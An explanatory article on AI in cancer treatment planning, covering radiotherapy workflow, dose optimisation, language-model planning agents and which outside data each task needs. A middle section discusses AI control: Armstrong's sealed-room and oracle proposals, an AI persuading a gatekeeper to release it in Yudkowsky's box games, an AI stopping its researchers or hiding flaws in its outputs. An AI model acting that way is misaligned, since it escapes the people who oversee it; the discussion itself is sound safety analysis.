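# AI for planning cancer treatment, and how far to connect it to outside data

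## What treatment planning is and what connecting a system means

Cancer treatment planning means deciding which treatment a patient will get, how much of it, where in the body and when. The resulting set of instructions is called the treatment plan. Hospitals have long used software for the calculations. AI now also does parts of the job that used to need a specialist's judgement, such as outlining organs on a scan, choosing the settings of a radiotherapy plan or recommending a drug. Some of these systems run entirely inside the hospital, while others send data to remote servers or look things up in medical databases and on the web.

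Planning involves two decisions. One is the choice of treatment: surgery, drugs, radiation or a combination. This choice is usually made by a tumour board, a regular meeting where specialists agree on a patient's treatment as a group. The US National Cancer Institute's *tumor board review* entry lists surgeons, cancer doctors, pathologists, radiologists, genetics experts and nurses among those who may attend. According to the review *Multidisciplinary Team Meetings*, guidelines in the UK, France, the Netherlands, the United States and Australia call for almost every patient's case to go to such a meeting before treatment, though how the meetings work varies widely between institutions.

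The other decision is how to deliver the chosen treatment, which is closer to engineering. If the board has chosen radiation, someone has to work out how much to give, to exactly which tissue, from which directions and over how many days. Drugs need a similar calculation of dose and timing.

### A radiotherapy patient, from scan to last session

Radiotherapy destroys tumour cells with high-energy radiation, usually from a linear accelerator, a machine that rotates around the patient. About half of all cancer patients need radiotherapy at some point, according to the *Position Statement on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Radiation Oncology* (2024) from Ireland's national cancer programme (NCCP).

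Absorbed dose is measured in grays (Gy), or joules of energy per kilogram of tissue. Hospitals normally split the total dose into sessions, called fractions, because healthy tissue can partly recover between them. In the National Academies' *The Potential for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Radiation Health Fields* (2025), Steve Jiang, a medical physicist at the University of Texas Southwestern, described a typical course as about 2 Gy a day up to a total of 60–70 Gy, or 30 to 35 fractions. Stereotactic treatment, a newer and more tightly focused method, gives about 18 Gy per fraction and 54 Gy in total. Treatment meant only to relieve symptoms can be much simpler. At the centre that ran the study *Diagnostic CT-Based Palliative Radiotherapy Using kV Image Verification*, the usual prescriptions are 8 Gy in one fraction or 20 Gy in five.

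Suppose a patient has a throat tumour and the plan is 70 Gy in 35 fractions. *Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* (Xia, Sintay and colleagues, 2021) sets out who does what in an American department. First, a radiation oncologist, the doctor in charge, meets the patient, confirms that radiotherapy makes sense and ideally writes an initial prescription.

The next step is the planning scan, which staff call simulation. The patient lies in a CT scanner in the position they will hold during treatment. Radiation therapists, who run the scanner and later the treatment machine, check the patient's name and consent form, the site and side of the body to be treated, and whether the patient is pregnant or has an implanted device such as a pacemaker. They also mark a reference point on the skin so that the patient can lie in the same place every day.

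The next step is contouring, or outlining structures on the scan. The target is the tissue that must receive the prescribed dose. It includes the visible tumour, nearby tissue that may hold tumour cells, and a margin for movement. Organs at risk are healthy tissues whose dose must stay below a limit; for a throat tumour they include the spinal cord and the jawbone. Only the radiation oncologist may decide where the tumour volumes lie. The oncologist can delegate outlining the organs at risk but must approve every outline. AI is more established in contouring than in any other planning step in routine care. In January 2024, the NCCP described AI contouring as already widely adopted in Ireland's public and private centres and said it could save more than half the time at some treatment sites.

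The oncologist's prescription gives the site, the technique, the total dose and the number of fractions. Dose goals accompany the prescription and set numerical requirements for the plan. In *OpenGray*, Nusrat and Thind (2026) examined brain treatments of 21 Gy in one fraction. No more than 10 cubic centimetres of normal brain could receive 12 Gy or more, and no point in the target could receive more than 26.5 Gy. A hard goal is one that the plan must meet.

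The planner, often a dosimetrist (a specialist in calculating dose) and sometimes a medical physicist, now takes over. The planner works in the treatment planning system, the hospital software that calculates the radiation dose a plan would deliver, and adjusts the settings until the dose meets the goals. The goals conflict, since raising the dose to a target that touches the jawbone tends to raise the dose to the jawbone too. If the planner cannot meet them all, Xia and colleagues want the planner to agree on a compromise with the oncologist and write it down.

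The finished plan often has to move from the planning system into a separate record system that guides the treatment machine. A medical physicist reviews the plan before the first treatment session. As part of that review, an independent calculation of the dose should come within 5% of the planning system's figure. The radiation therapists then run their own check, which deliberately overlaps with the physicist's for critical items such as the prescription and the isocentre, the point in the body around which the machine turns. Xia and colleagues cite US incident reports in which 15% of events involved a wrong isocentre, and others in which a third of the errors arose during planning and pre-treatment review. These are shares of the incidents that staff reported, so they show roughly where errors cluster but are a poor guide to how often errors affect patients.

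The patient then comes in for the daily fractions. At each one, therapists position the patient and take images to confirm the position. A physicist reviews the chart at least once every five fractions. If the dose per fraction has to change partway through, the department treats the result as a new plan and checks it from the start.

Job titles differ by country. In Britain, as Macmillan Cancer Support's *Your radiotherapy team* explains, the doctor is called a clinical oncologist, and radiographers do the work of American radiation therapists.

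### A drug patient

When a tumour board chooses chemotherapy, the plan is shorter, but errors can be just as serious. The doctor usually starts from a regimen, a standard recipe of drugs, doses and timings. At Shizuoka General Hospital in Japan, doctors must pick a regimen that the hospital has already registered in its record system, according to *A retrospective study comparing interventions by oncology and non‐oncology pharmacists*. The software then calculates the doses from the patient's characteristics, and the doctor can adjust them.

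Many of these doses depend on body surface area, which the software derives from height and weight. The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) therefore wants two people to verify both measurements before a new treatment. Its *Antineoplastic Therapy Administration Safety Standards for Adult and Pediatric Oncology* (2024) also require the record to show how the prescriber calculated the dose and from which values. For drugs given by injection or infusion, the standards require four verifications: before preparation, during preparation, before the drug goes to the patient, and at the patient's side.

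A pharmacist's review comes before most of that and finds many problems. *Clinical, economic and organizational impact of pharmacist interventions on injectable antineoplastic prescriptions* (Zecchini, Vo and colleagues, 2020) covers ten weeks at a hospital pharmacy in Grenoble, France. The pharmacists compared each new prescription with the tumour board's decision, the guidelines and the patient's data. Of 1,989 prescriptions, 200 (10.1%) had a problem. More than half of the 237 corrections concerned a dose that was too high or too low, often because the doctor had forgotten to reduce it after side effects in an earlier course. Expert panels judged that 21 of the corrections could have prevented a hospital stay or permanent disability. The hospital already had electronic prescribing and standard regimens, which had not prevented these errors.

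### Language models, agents and retrieval

The contouring tools in routine use process images, but much of the newer work relies on language models. A language model is an AI model trained on a very large amount of text. It answers in text and can call other software. It sometimes produces fluent but false statements, called hallucinations.

An agent is a language model that takes a series of actions with software tools to finish a task. Nusrat and Thind, of Henry Ford Health in Detroit, gave their planning agents nine tools. The tools let an agent read the case, set objectives, run the optimisation and compare the dose with the goals. The agent could then either submit the plan or escalate, which means to stop and refer the case to a human.

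Retrieval means fetching documents when someone asks a question and giving them to the model with the question. The model can then use this year's guideline instead of relying on what it learned in training. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (Ding, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) lists retrieval among the main defences against hallucination, along with further training on expert-checked material and using ordinary software to check dose limits.

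### Five kinds of connection

A connection is any route by which data or instructions enter or leave the system. The term "connected" covers at least five properties, each with its own risk, though people often talk about them as one.

RadOnc-GPT, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, fetches patient data from hospital records by itself. Ding and colleagues report that it extracted treatment plans with 99.4% accuracy. Researchers also had it look for recurrences and radiation damage to bone in 895 patients, and most of its mismatches with the hospital's registry were errors in the registry. So the fetching seems to work well, and the bigger worry is a record that is wrong or out of date. For example, the dose of carboplatin, a common chemotherapy drug, depends on kidney function, which doctors estimate from the level of creatinine in the blood. Zecchini and colleagues, the Grenoble pharmacists,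 found that doses were often too low because nobody had updated the creatinine value, and an AI that reads the same record will make the same mistake.

**Incoming reference knowledge** includes guidelines, trial results, drug databases and anything else that is true of patients in general. The review *Intelligent Support for Radiotherapy* (2026) describes a group that used ChatGPT to extract contouring rules from professional guidelines, then used those rules to steer a contouring model for cervical cancer. In a test on only 32 patients, the results scored 0.91 for the bladder and about 0.80 for the target, where 1 means perfect overlap with the reference outline. Reference knowledge doesn't require a live connection. Shizuoka's registered regimens, for example, are stored in the hospital's own system. A stored copy can become outdated, while a live source can contain false material that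 someone planted (data poisoning) or text that the model wrongly treats as an instruction (prompt injection).

One kind of connection sends patient data out of the clinic. The Radiation Planning Assistant, from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, is a web service for clinics that are short of planning staff. A clinic uploads a CT scan and a request form. According to MD Anderson's *Radiation Planning Assistant* (2024), the data go to the service's servers without the patient's identity, and the service sends back contours and a plan. *Radiation Planning Assistant* (2023) describes a two-step version in which the clinic corrects the contours before planning continues. US regulators cleared the service in 2023 and clinical use began in 2024, according to MD Anderson's *Radiation Planning Assistant* website. The risks are loss of privacy and dependence on a server that the clinic doesn't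 control.

Connecting a planning system to an outside model can improve its decisions. Nusrat and Thind ran the same planning agent on Terra, a large commercial model they accessed online, and on Ministral 3 8B, a small open model on a desktop workstation. On tasks with a known right answer, the agent decided correctly 92.1% of the time with Terra and 43.5% with Ministral. I think this gap overstates what a hospital would lose by staying offline, because Ministral is a very small model and a hospital with better hardware could run a much stronger one.

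An agent that plans treatment has to send commands to other software. SAGE, a planning agent that Nusrat and Thind also studied, sends its settings to Eclipse, a commercial treatment planning system, which then calculates the dose. In one of 39 logged runs, the agent shortened its list of seven objectives, and only the first, a limit on the dose to part of the optic nerves, reached Eclipse. Eclipse calculated no new dose in that attempt or the next, and someone who looked only at the final goal values would have missed the fault. This failure was harmless because it produced nothing, but a partial command that produced a plausible plan would be worrying.

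**Software updates.** If the supplier of a contouring tool sends out a retrained version overnight, the tool might draw the edge of a gland two millimetres further out the next morning, even though nobody in the department has changed a setting. New versions are often better. Ding and colleagues note that GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on a 100-question exam in radiotherapy physics. The NCCP calls for rigorous validation on local data, partly because AI performance is known to drop on data from elsewhere. But that validation applies to the version the hospital tested, and an update can put it out of date without anyone noticing. Xia and colleagues recommend that every plan report record the version of the planning system, which at least lets a physicist trace a strange plan back to a change. Refusing all updates isn't safe either, because known faults then stay in place.

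Disconnecting a planning AI from the internet removes only some of these connections. An AI on a hospital workstation still reads the patient's record and sends settings to the planning system, and someone will eventually install an update. The treatment machine needs the hospital network too. *Radiation Oncology 101*, a trade-press introduction for equipment technicians published by 24x7, notes that a linear accelerator cannot treat anyone without its link to the server. A radiotherapy department therefore can't avoid connections entirely, but it can decide which of the five to give a treatment-planning AI. To do that, it has to know which ones the AI needs and what risks they carry.

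## Does a system that designs cancer treatments need the outside world?

The simplest way to avoid the risks of connecting a system to outside data is to leave it unconnected. In 2015 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, described how an AI far more capable than any person might work on curing cancer without a connection. His post, *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!*, is a thought experiment about controlling such an AI, not a design for hospital software. But it takes isolation further than any hospital could, which makes it easier to see what a sealed system would lack.

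### The sealed room

Armstrong starts with an extremely detailed computer model of a sealed room. The room contains a simulated person, enough food, drink and air to last them a month, and medical equipment such as programmable surgical tools, a kit for mixing chemicals and a loudspeaker. The AI can send commands into the model and get information back. Its goals concern only what happens in the model, whereas an ordinary "boxed" AI runs on a locked-down computer but may still have goals about the outside world.

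The procedure then goes like this:

1. The researchers give the simulated person an advanced cancer and write a rough definition of "alive and not having cancer".
2. The AI looks for commands that bring the person into that state, and reports what it did.
3. The researchers inspect the result. Armstrong expects the first "cure" to kill the patient through some gap in the definition. A definition that asked only for a heartbeat and no tumour cells, for example, would accept a patient without a brain. The researchers tighten the definition, perhaps add tools, and run the whole thing again.
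4. Once a cure meets their requirements, they study how it works and try to adapt it to real patients. They can also vary the cancer and demand a method that works in every case.

The safety argument depends on the AI's goals. If the AI cares about nothing outside the room, it has no reason to hide a trap for readers in its report. It must also not care about its own future runs, or it might try to influence the researchers between runs. Armstrong's suggested methods include resetting it each time.

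He takes seriously the danger that the AI might build a second intelligent system inside the room as a tool. He proposes asking the AI whether the room contains one, and changing the room until the answer is no. He thinks a rule against building one would work less well, because it would give the AI a reason to look for something the wording didn't cover. He also wants the simulated patient to be obedient and not very bright, so that the AI has no need to manipulate them and can't use them for anything complicated.

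Armstrong acknowledges that the model of the patient has to be nearly perfect, which requires at least a working software copy of a human brain. He calls the problem of using a worse model unsolved, and it may stay unsolved for a long time. Emilia Javorsky, a physician who directs the Futures Program at the Future of Life Institute, told the Center for Humane Technology in April 2026 that even a planet covered in computer chips couldn't simulate one minute of a person's biology. She was talking about simulation from the laws of physics up. A useful model could surely leave a lot out, but nobody knows what it can leave out and still model cancer accurately.

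Each time the researchers reject a cure and run the AI again, they select for cures that they will approve of. After enough rounds, they may end up with a method that looks right to them but doesn't work. Armstrong also warns against treating good behaviour in the room as evidence that the AI would be safe outside it, because the two settings differ too much.

### What the commenters said

Readers of the post raised several objections. The most uncomfortable was that a simulated person detailed enough to yield a real cure might be conscious, in which case the simulation would amount to torture. Armstrong replied that he hadn't thought of that. He said that cancer was only an example, that deliberate torture was very unlikely, and that some people might volunteer if it meant a cure for everyone. The commenter answered that an AI with no instruction to use anaesthetic would still cause long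 periods of intense pain. I don't see a good answer in the thread, because a useful simulation needs the same detail that might make the patient conscious.

Another reader doubted that the AI would ignore the real world. The reader argued that because the researchers keep giving its patients cancer, the surest cure might be to stop the researchers. The reader compared it to an AI whose only goal is to win an online shooting game, and which finds out who its opponents are so that it can harass them. Someone replied that the game-playing AI works out for itself what the world is like, while Armstrong's AI takes a fixed model as given and treats the room as one enormous maths problem, like factoring a large number. They conceded that building an AI that works this way is a separate problem. Another commenter thought it might be harder than boxing an AI in the usual way, since someone would have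 to prove that nothing the AI learns ever refers to anything beyond the room.

The most important objection for treatment planning was that an AI with a fixed picture of the world can't correct that picture. Defenders answered that the AI could still invent a lot from the physics in the model, such as a new drug molecule. One of them suggested pausing the simulation whenever it reached uncertain science, doing the experiment in reality and feeding in the result. That seems sensible, but it would also connect the AI to the outside world.

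The sealed room also depended on outside knowledge, because someone had to put everything relevant about the human body into the model before closing the door. In a hospital, the equivalent is a snapshot, a dated and reviewed copy of outside information stored locally. A snapshot is fine for existing knowledge that changes slowly, but it can't contain what nobody has measured yet.

### An AI that only answers questions

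Armstrong's room is one of several proposals for AI that gives answers but takes no actions, usually called an oracle. Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed the idea at length in a 2012 paper. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion, covers much of the same ground and concludes that an oracle is safer than an AI that acts freely, but still not very safe.

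An AI cut off from the outside world might still persuade someone to let it out. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played the part of such an AI in five text conversations, and in three of them he talked the other player into letting him out, even though that player would have earned $10 for refusing. Five games are very few, but a highly capable AI would presumably argue better than Yudkowsky. A worry closer to medicine is that the AI could design something useful with a hidden flaw that nobody can detect. People might also come to depend on the AI so heavily that they wouldn't dare turn it off.

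Some of the controls discussed in the companion paper transfer poorly to cancer care. Limiting the oracle to "yes", "no" or "undetermined" would make manipulation much slower, but the oracle couldn't write a radiotherapy plan with only those answers. Limiting what the oracle can read gives weak protection, because a very capable AI can infer a lot from the questions people ask it. Random checking looks more practical. People choose a random sample of answers after the oracle has given them and check those thoroughly, which gives a fair estimate of how far to trust the rest. But this works only for questions that people could eventually answer themselves.

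Another criticism of oracles is that their owners won't keep them as oracles. An AI that acts is faster and more useful than one that waits for a human, so competition pushes owners to give it more access. Trading firms already let software buy and sell in fractions of a second, because waiting for a human to approve each trade would take too long. Someone close to death might also free a dangerous AI for even a small chance of survival, and from their point of view that could be a reasonable bet. Many cancer patients are in roughly that position. Cancer medicine also already gives AI some of this access, since the planning agents that Nusrat and Thind studied send settings directly to other software.

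### When the instruction is wrong

Isolation doesn't help if the AI faithfully pursues a badly specified goal. MindStudio's *Stuart Russell's Cancer Cure Thought Experiment* retells a well-known example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent AI told to cure cancer might run experiments on millions of people because that would be the fastest way. The goal sounds good, but it leaves out nearly everything else people care about.

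Russell's essay *If We Succeed* (2022) makes the general argument. Developers usually give an AI a fixed objective and let it find the best way to achieve it. That works for chess, where the rules define winning exactly. Outside such settings, Russell argues, people have very little chance of writing down everything they want, and a more capable AI will pursue the incomplete version more effectively. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also uses curing cancer as an example, in this case of an objective that rewards the outcome and leaves the method open. It sets out conditions under which almost any such objective leads to catastrophe if the AI is capable enough. These are theoretical results about extremely capable systems, and today's contouring software is far less capable.

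A mild form of the problem is familiar in radiotherapy, though. Software that optimises the dose protects only the organs that a human planner has listed. If the planner forgets one, the software may send radiation through it, because nothing in the objective penalises that.

Russell proposes building AI that treats its objective as uncertain and keeps learning what people want. He names medical treatment as a case where nobody can specify the objective in advance, because the preferences of patients, families, doctors, insurers and taxpayers all matter and differ from case to case. One patient with throat cancer may accept a higher risk of a dry mouth for a slightly better chance of survival, while another may not. An AI has to learn that preference from the patient or the doctor, so Russell's kind of AI would need contact with people in the clinic but could work without the web.

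### Would narrow tools be enough?

The heads of several AI companies say that much more capable AI will help cure cancer. If that is true, keeping medical AI narrow and closed off could lead to many preventable deaths. Javorsky challenges this claim in her essay *AI vs Cancer* (2026) and in the Center for Humane Technology interview.

Javorsky mainly argues that medicine is short of data, not intelligence. The AI successes so far come from purpose-built models trained on well-organised data to read mammograms, predict whether a drug will be toxic, or check during surgery whether the whole tumour is out. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from a databank that scientists had spent decades filling. Cancer has no equivalent databank. More than 90% of the treatments that work in mice fail in people, and Javorsky says most cancer trials have to follow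 patients for five or six years. She thinks the money should go into measurement, and points to UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for about 20 years.

She also compares the more than $540 billion that companies may spend on advanced AI in 2026 with the $7.2 billion budget of the US National Cancer Institute. The comparison is not quite fair, since the first figure covers AI of every kind and the second covers only one agency in one country.

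Transformer, a publication about AI policy, made a similar case in mid-2026 and added that measuring what is inside a cell kills it. A biopsy therefore shows some of the tumour's cells at one moment. Nobody can watch those same cells evolve, and no amount of reasoning can supply the missing measurements.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre reaches a similar conclusion out of concern about AI risk. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues for a halt to AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, and for building controllable tools instead. He says in the chapter *Engineering the future* that biologists and medical researchers with powerful tools could get most of the benefit. He admits that curing all diseases would take longer this way and calls the delay "a real cost". He would allow a good deal more than specialised image readers, including general question-answering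 systems as long as they stay passive.

People on the other side think the delay matters more. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that 170,000 people die every day, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. His simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out to about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability *x*, the launch raises life expectancy when

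(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The model counts only people who are already alive, and it leans very heavily on the 1,400. If superintelligence added 20 years of life instead, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the acceptable risk would fall to 33%. So the calculation can't settle the argument with Javorsky, because it assumes the medical progress that she doubts. Bostrom's fuller models also often favour a delay of some years, if safety research makes good use of the time.

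In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and so has an obvious interest in the matter, expects AI to produce many more drug candidates, with larger effects and fewer side effects, and new types of therapy. Larger effects allow smaller trials, and simulation could replace some steps before and during a trial. The scientist Ruxandra Teslo objects, in the Transformer article, that a better drug isn't automatically quicker to prove. Both have a point, because a trial can stop early if one group is obviously living longer, but it takes five years to find out how many patients are still in remission after five years.

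The record so far doesn't settle whether such a system needs the outside world. Transformer reported that no drug labelled as AI-discovered had reached the market, but Amodei estimates that getting a drug through the regulators usually takes seven or eight years, so one designed with recent AI models could hardly have arrived yet. The cancer researcher Trey Ideker told Fortune (2025) that AI and big data could make "a massive dent" in cancer within eight years, but that AI alone wouldn't solve it, which seems about right to me.

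This dispute is about inventing treatments, but hospitals mostly need to choose and deliver existing ones. Narrow tools are clearly enough for some of that work, such as contouring. It is less clear whether they are enough for a planning agent, because the large general model did much better than the small one in Nusrat and Thind's comparison.

### What isolation does for a real patient

Radiotherapy already has something like Armstrong's room. The treatment planning system tests each plan on a model of the patient built from the scan, so a bad first attempt hurts nobody. This works because physicists understand very well how radiation deposits energy in tissue. The model predicts the dose, which is much easier than predicting whether the tumour will die.

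The analogy fails when the plan is used to treat a patient. Armstrong's researchers can study a cure for as long as they like before anyone uses it, but a hospital has a patient waiting, and once the staff approve a plan, a machine or a nurse carries it out. Isolation limits what the system can do to other computers and what outsiders can do to it, but it doesn't make the plan correct. If a fully offline system puts the target two centimetres too low for the throat cancer patient with 35 fractions ahead, and the checks miss the error, the patient still gets the radiation in the wrong place.

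Isolating the system from outside data can make the plan worse, because patients change. Over seven weeks of treatment, a person may lose weight, the tumour may shrink, and the outlines from the first scan may no longer fit. A patient on chemotherapy may have weaker kidneys by the third course than at the first. A system without access to the hospital's records would keep using the old creatinine value, the error that the Grenoble pharmacists found. Armstrong's AI never faces this problem because its patient is part of the model, but a system planning treatment for a real patient needs fresh measurements from the clinic.

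### Which data each task needs

Those measurements are **local and current**. They come from the hospital and can go out of date within days. Guidelines, dose limits and standard drug regimens are **outside and slow-changing**, so the hospital can store a copy and replace it on a schedule. Only a few things are **outside and live**, meaning they change too fast for a stored copy to stay accurate.

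Contouring and dose calculation need no live outside data. Drug dosing needs almost none, since a hospital can store its regimens. Drug choice depends more on outside knowledge, because new drugs and trial results change the recommendations, but a recent snapshot covers most cases. The main exception is an urgent safety warning, which a person can pass on to the system.

Trial matching, or finding a clinical trial that a patient could join, needs current data. A trial that was recruiting last month may be full today, so a system using an old list may send patients to trials that can't take them. Inventing a therapy needs the most contact with the outside world, since much of the necessary information doesn't exist until someone does the experiment.

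| Task | Local and current | Outside and slow-changing | Outside and live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contouring | Planning scan, diagnosis, earlier treatment | Contouring guidelines | None |
| Dose calculation | Scan, approved outlines, prescription, measurements of the treatment machine | Dose limits for organs, physics data | None |
| Drug choice | Tumour type and stage, genetic tests, other illnesses and medicines, the patient's wishes | Guidelines, drug approvals, trial results | Occasionally, a safety warning or a drug shortage |
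| Drug dose | Height, weight, kidney function, side effects so far | Standard regimens, rules for reducing doses | Occasionally, a safety warning |
| Trial matching | Diagnosis, test results, treatment history | Most entry criteria | Which trials are open and have places |
| Inventing a new therapy | Tissue samples and outcomes from patients | Published research, databases of proteins and molecules | Results of new experiments and trials |

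## Calculating a radiotherapy plan with AI

Once the treatment planning system has the scan, the approved outlines and the prescription, it calculates how much radiation to send from each direction so that the target gets its dose and the organs at risk stay under their limits. Most AI planning tools prepare the inputs to this calculation, or adjust settings that a planner would otherwise adjust by hand, and leave the calculation itself unchanged.

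### Dose as a sum of small beams

A linear accelerator treats the patient from several directions. The planning software divides the beam from each direction into many narrow beamlets and gives each one its own intensity. On the machine, metal leaves slide in and out of the beam to produce this pattern of intensities. The software also divides the patient's body into small cubes, or voxels.

The dose to a voxel is the sum of what all the beamlets contribute to it, so the whole calculation fits on one line:

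*d* = *Ax*

Here *x* is the list of beamlet intensities and *d* is the list of doses, one for each voxel. *A* is a large table in which each entry gives the dose that one beamlet, at an intensity of 1, adds to one voxel. The patient's anatomy, the beam directions and the machine determine *A*, so once those are settled the planner can change only *x*. *RadOncGym* (Miao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula in a test environment for planning agents, with nine beams equally spaced around the patient.

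Getting *d* from *x* takes only multiplication and addition. Planning is harder because the doctor starts with a rough idea of the dose the patient should get, and the software has to search for intensities that produce it. Often none exist, because a beam can only add dose, and it also irradiates the tissue in front of the tumour and behind it.

### An example with two beamlets

Suppose a plan has only two beamlets, with intensities *x*₁ and *x*₂, and that the target, the spinal cord and the skin are one voxel each. Beamlet 1 passes close to the cord, and beamlet 2 gives a lot of dose to the skin:

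- Target dose = 1.0·*x*₁ + 0.8·*x*₂, which must reach 60 Gy
- Spinal cord dose = 0.6·*x*₁ + 0.1·*x*₂, limit 20 Gy
- Skin dose = 0.2·*x*₁ + 0.9·*x*₂, limit 50 Gy

Either beamlet alone can deliver 60 Gy to the target, but beamlet 1 then overdoses the cord and beamlet 2 overdoses the skin. A mixture works:

| Intensities (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Target | Spinal cord | Skin | Meets the goals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
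| (60, 0) | 60 Gy | 36 Gy | 12 Gy | No, cord too high |
| (0, 75) | 60 Gy | 7.5 Gy | 67.5 Gy | No, skin too high |
| (24, 45) | 60 Gy | 18.9 Gy | 45.3 Gy | Yes |

Now suppose the doctor lowers the skin limit to 40 Gy. The plan in the last row fails, and so does every other plan. With these numbers, whatever the intensities are,

target dose = (37 × cord dose + 19 × skin dose) ÷ 26.

If the cord gets at most 20 Gy and the skin at most 40 Gy, the target can get at most 1,500 ÷ 26, or about 57.7 Gy, down from 65 Gy with the old skin limit of 50 Gy. A better search can't raise this maximum, with or without AI. Someone has to relax a goal, accept a lower target dose, or change the beam directions, which changes *A*.

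### Goals for a whole organ

A real organ contains thousands of voxels with different doses. Planners therefore look at a dose-volume histogram, a curve that shows what share of the organ gets at least each dose. Most dose goals are points on this curve. D99 is the minimum dose that 99% of a structure gets, so planners use it to check that no significant part of the target gets too little. D0.1cc is the lowest dose within the most heavily irradiated 0.1 cubic centimetres. It is close to the maximum dose but doesn't depend on a single odd voxel.

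Miao and colleagues set dose goals for the target and for healthy organs in their test environment. For a target with a prescription of 70 Gy, D99 must be at least 66.5 Gy, or 95% of the prescription. For the spinal cord, D0.1cc may be at most 45 Gy, because damage at one point can paralyse everything below it. The mean dose to each parotid, one of the large salivary glands, may be at most 26 Gy, because a gland can still produce saliva if part of it survives.

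The curve doesn't show where in the organ the dose falls. Two plans can have the same histogram even if the hottest spot is in the middle of the tumour in one and at the edge, next to a nerve, in the other. So planners also look at the dose on the scan itself.

Real cases often resemble the version of the example with no solution. Miao and colleagues checked the expert reference plans for 60 head and neck patients against ten such goals, and only 15% of the plans met every goal that applied. The experts presumably made sensible compromises. A planning system therefore needs a way to decide which goals to miss and by how much.

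It usually does this with penalties. The software squares the amount by which a plan misses each goal, multiplies it by a weight for that goal, and searches for the plan with the lowest total. In the two-beamlet example with the 40 Gy skin limit, equal weights give 59.4 Gy in the target, 20.9 Gy in the cord and 40.5 Gy in the skin, so the plan misses all three goals slightly. If the planner makes the cord's weight 100 times larger, the doses become 58.5, 20.0 and 41.1 Gy. The cord is now practically at its limit, but the target and the skin miss their goals by more. A planner spends much of the job changing weights and limits, running the software again and looking at the new curves.

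### Where AI enters

The national cancer hospital in Beijing uses AI much more for contouring than for the planning that follows, the physicist Jianrong Dai said in a 2026 interview in Kovalchuk, Court and colleagues' *Global spotlight editorial*. The previous year, AI outlined the targets and organs of all 11,519 patients, and doctors reviewed the outlines and corrected them where necessary. AI helped with planning for only 1,584 of those patients (13.8%), and only by suggesting starting values for head and neck and lung cases.

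Those suggestions come from dose prediction. A neural network learns from past plans which dose distribution usually goes with which anatomy, then predicts one for a new patient. The prediction is useful because it differs from patient to patient. If the tumour touches the left parotid, the network will predict a high dose there, and the planner won't waste time on an impossible limit. But the prediction doesn't include the beamlet intensities a plan needs, and there may be no intensities *x* that produce the predicted dose. A further step, dose mimicking, searches for intensities whose dose comes as close to the prediction as possible. A network trained on old plans also tends to reproduce the habits of the people who made them.

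A reinforcement learning program changes a weight or other setting, receives a score for the resulting plan, and learns over many attempts which changes tend to raise the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Automated Treatment Planning for a Rotating Gamma System* applies this method to a machine that treats brain tumours with gamma rays. In 15 cases, planning by hand took an average of 36 minutes and the automatic planner took about 6. The weak point is that an expert has to design the score, which can leave things out like any other fixed objective.

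Language-model agents can instead start from the doctor's written instructions. *Autonomous radiotherapy planning via agentic orchestration using a multimodal TPS-integrated compound AI platform* explains that such an agent can pick out both explicit limits, such as a mean parotid dose below 26 Gy, and preferences, such as giving priority to avoiding a dry mouth. The agent then changes settings in the planning system, reads the result and tries again. It also writes an explanation of each step for a physicist to read, though this may not give the real reason for the choice.

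A language model needs more than general language ability to plan radiotherapy. *An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System for Head and Neck Proton Radiotherapy Planning* (2026) compares an open model, Qwen3-14B, before and after further training for planning. For one patient, the user asked for less dose to the left optic nerve, the crossing point of the optic nerves, the left lens and the left parotid. The original model lowered each dose by less than 1 Gy, while the share of the high-dose target that got its full dose fell from 94% to 85%, which is clinically unacceptable. The trained model lowered the dose to the optic nerve by 5.5 Gy and to the parotid by 4.3 Gy, and target coverage fell by only 0.6%. The maximum dose in the target rose to 112% of the prescription, which was within the 115% limit.

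Another way to supply the missing skill is to put it in the language model's instructions. In *A Machine-to-Machine Knowledge-Guided LLM Agent for Generalizable Radiotherapy Treatment Planning*, Abrar, Jia and Chi (2026) had a reinforcement-learning program find which settings work, then gave those findings to a language model as text. On prostate and liver cases, the guided model needed far fewer attempts than the same kind of model without guidance.

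Miao and colleagues tested whether a language model could choose the weights for a radiotherapy plan better than the ordinary search methods that have been used for years. Their agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, chose 12 weights for each case. It could run the full optimisation only three times and otherwise relied on a quick estimate of plan quality. Compared with leaving all weights equal, it reduced the average miss per goal by 0.61 Gy. The best conventional method reduced it by 0.23 Gy with three full runs and 0.65 Gy with sixteen, but the sixteen runs took more than four times as long as the agent. The language model's main advantage here was therefore speed. Its plans still met every goal in only 20.5% of cases, and the benchmark uses a simplified dose model instead of a hospital's planning system.

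### One agent, from the goals to a finished plan

In *Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) connected OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to Eclipse, a commercial planning system, at Duke University. "Zero-shot" means that the model was given no earlier plans as examples. It used the same outlines as the human planners and the same prescription of 70 Gy to the high-dose target and 44 Gy to a larger region around it, in 2 Gy fractions.

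One of their cases shows the full cycle. The doctor wanted a median dose of 16 Gy in the left parotid, 30–35 Gy in the right parotid and 25–30 Gy in the larynx. The maximum dose was 45 Gy for the spinal cord with a 5 mm margin and 70 Gy for the jawbone. For the pharynx, the doctor had written only "minimize".

1. Eclipse calculated a starting plan that considered the targets alone.
2. The agent read the resulting doses and entered a first set of limits close to the doctor's goals. Where the doctor had given a range, it chose one end. For the pharynx it picked a median of 45 Gy, and explained that this was well below the current dose but probably still feasible.
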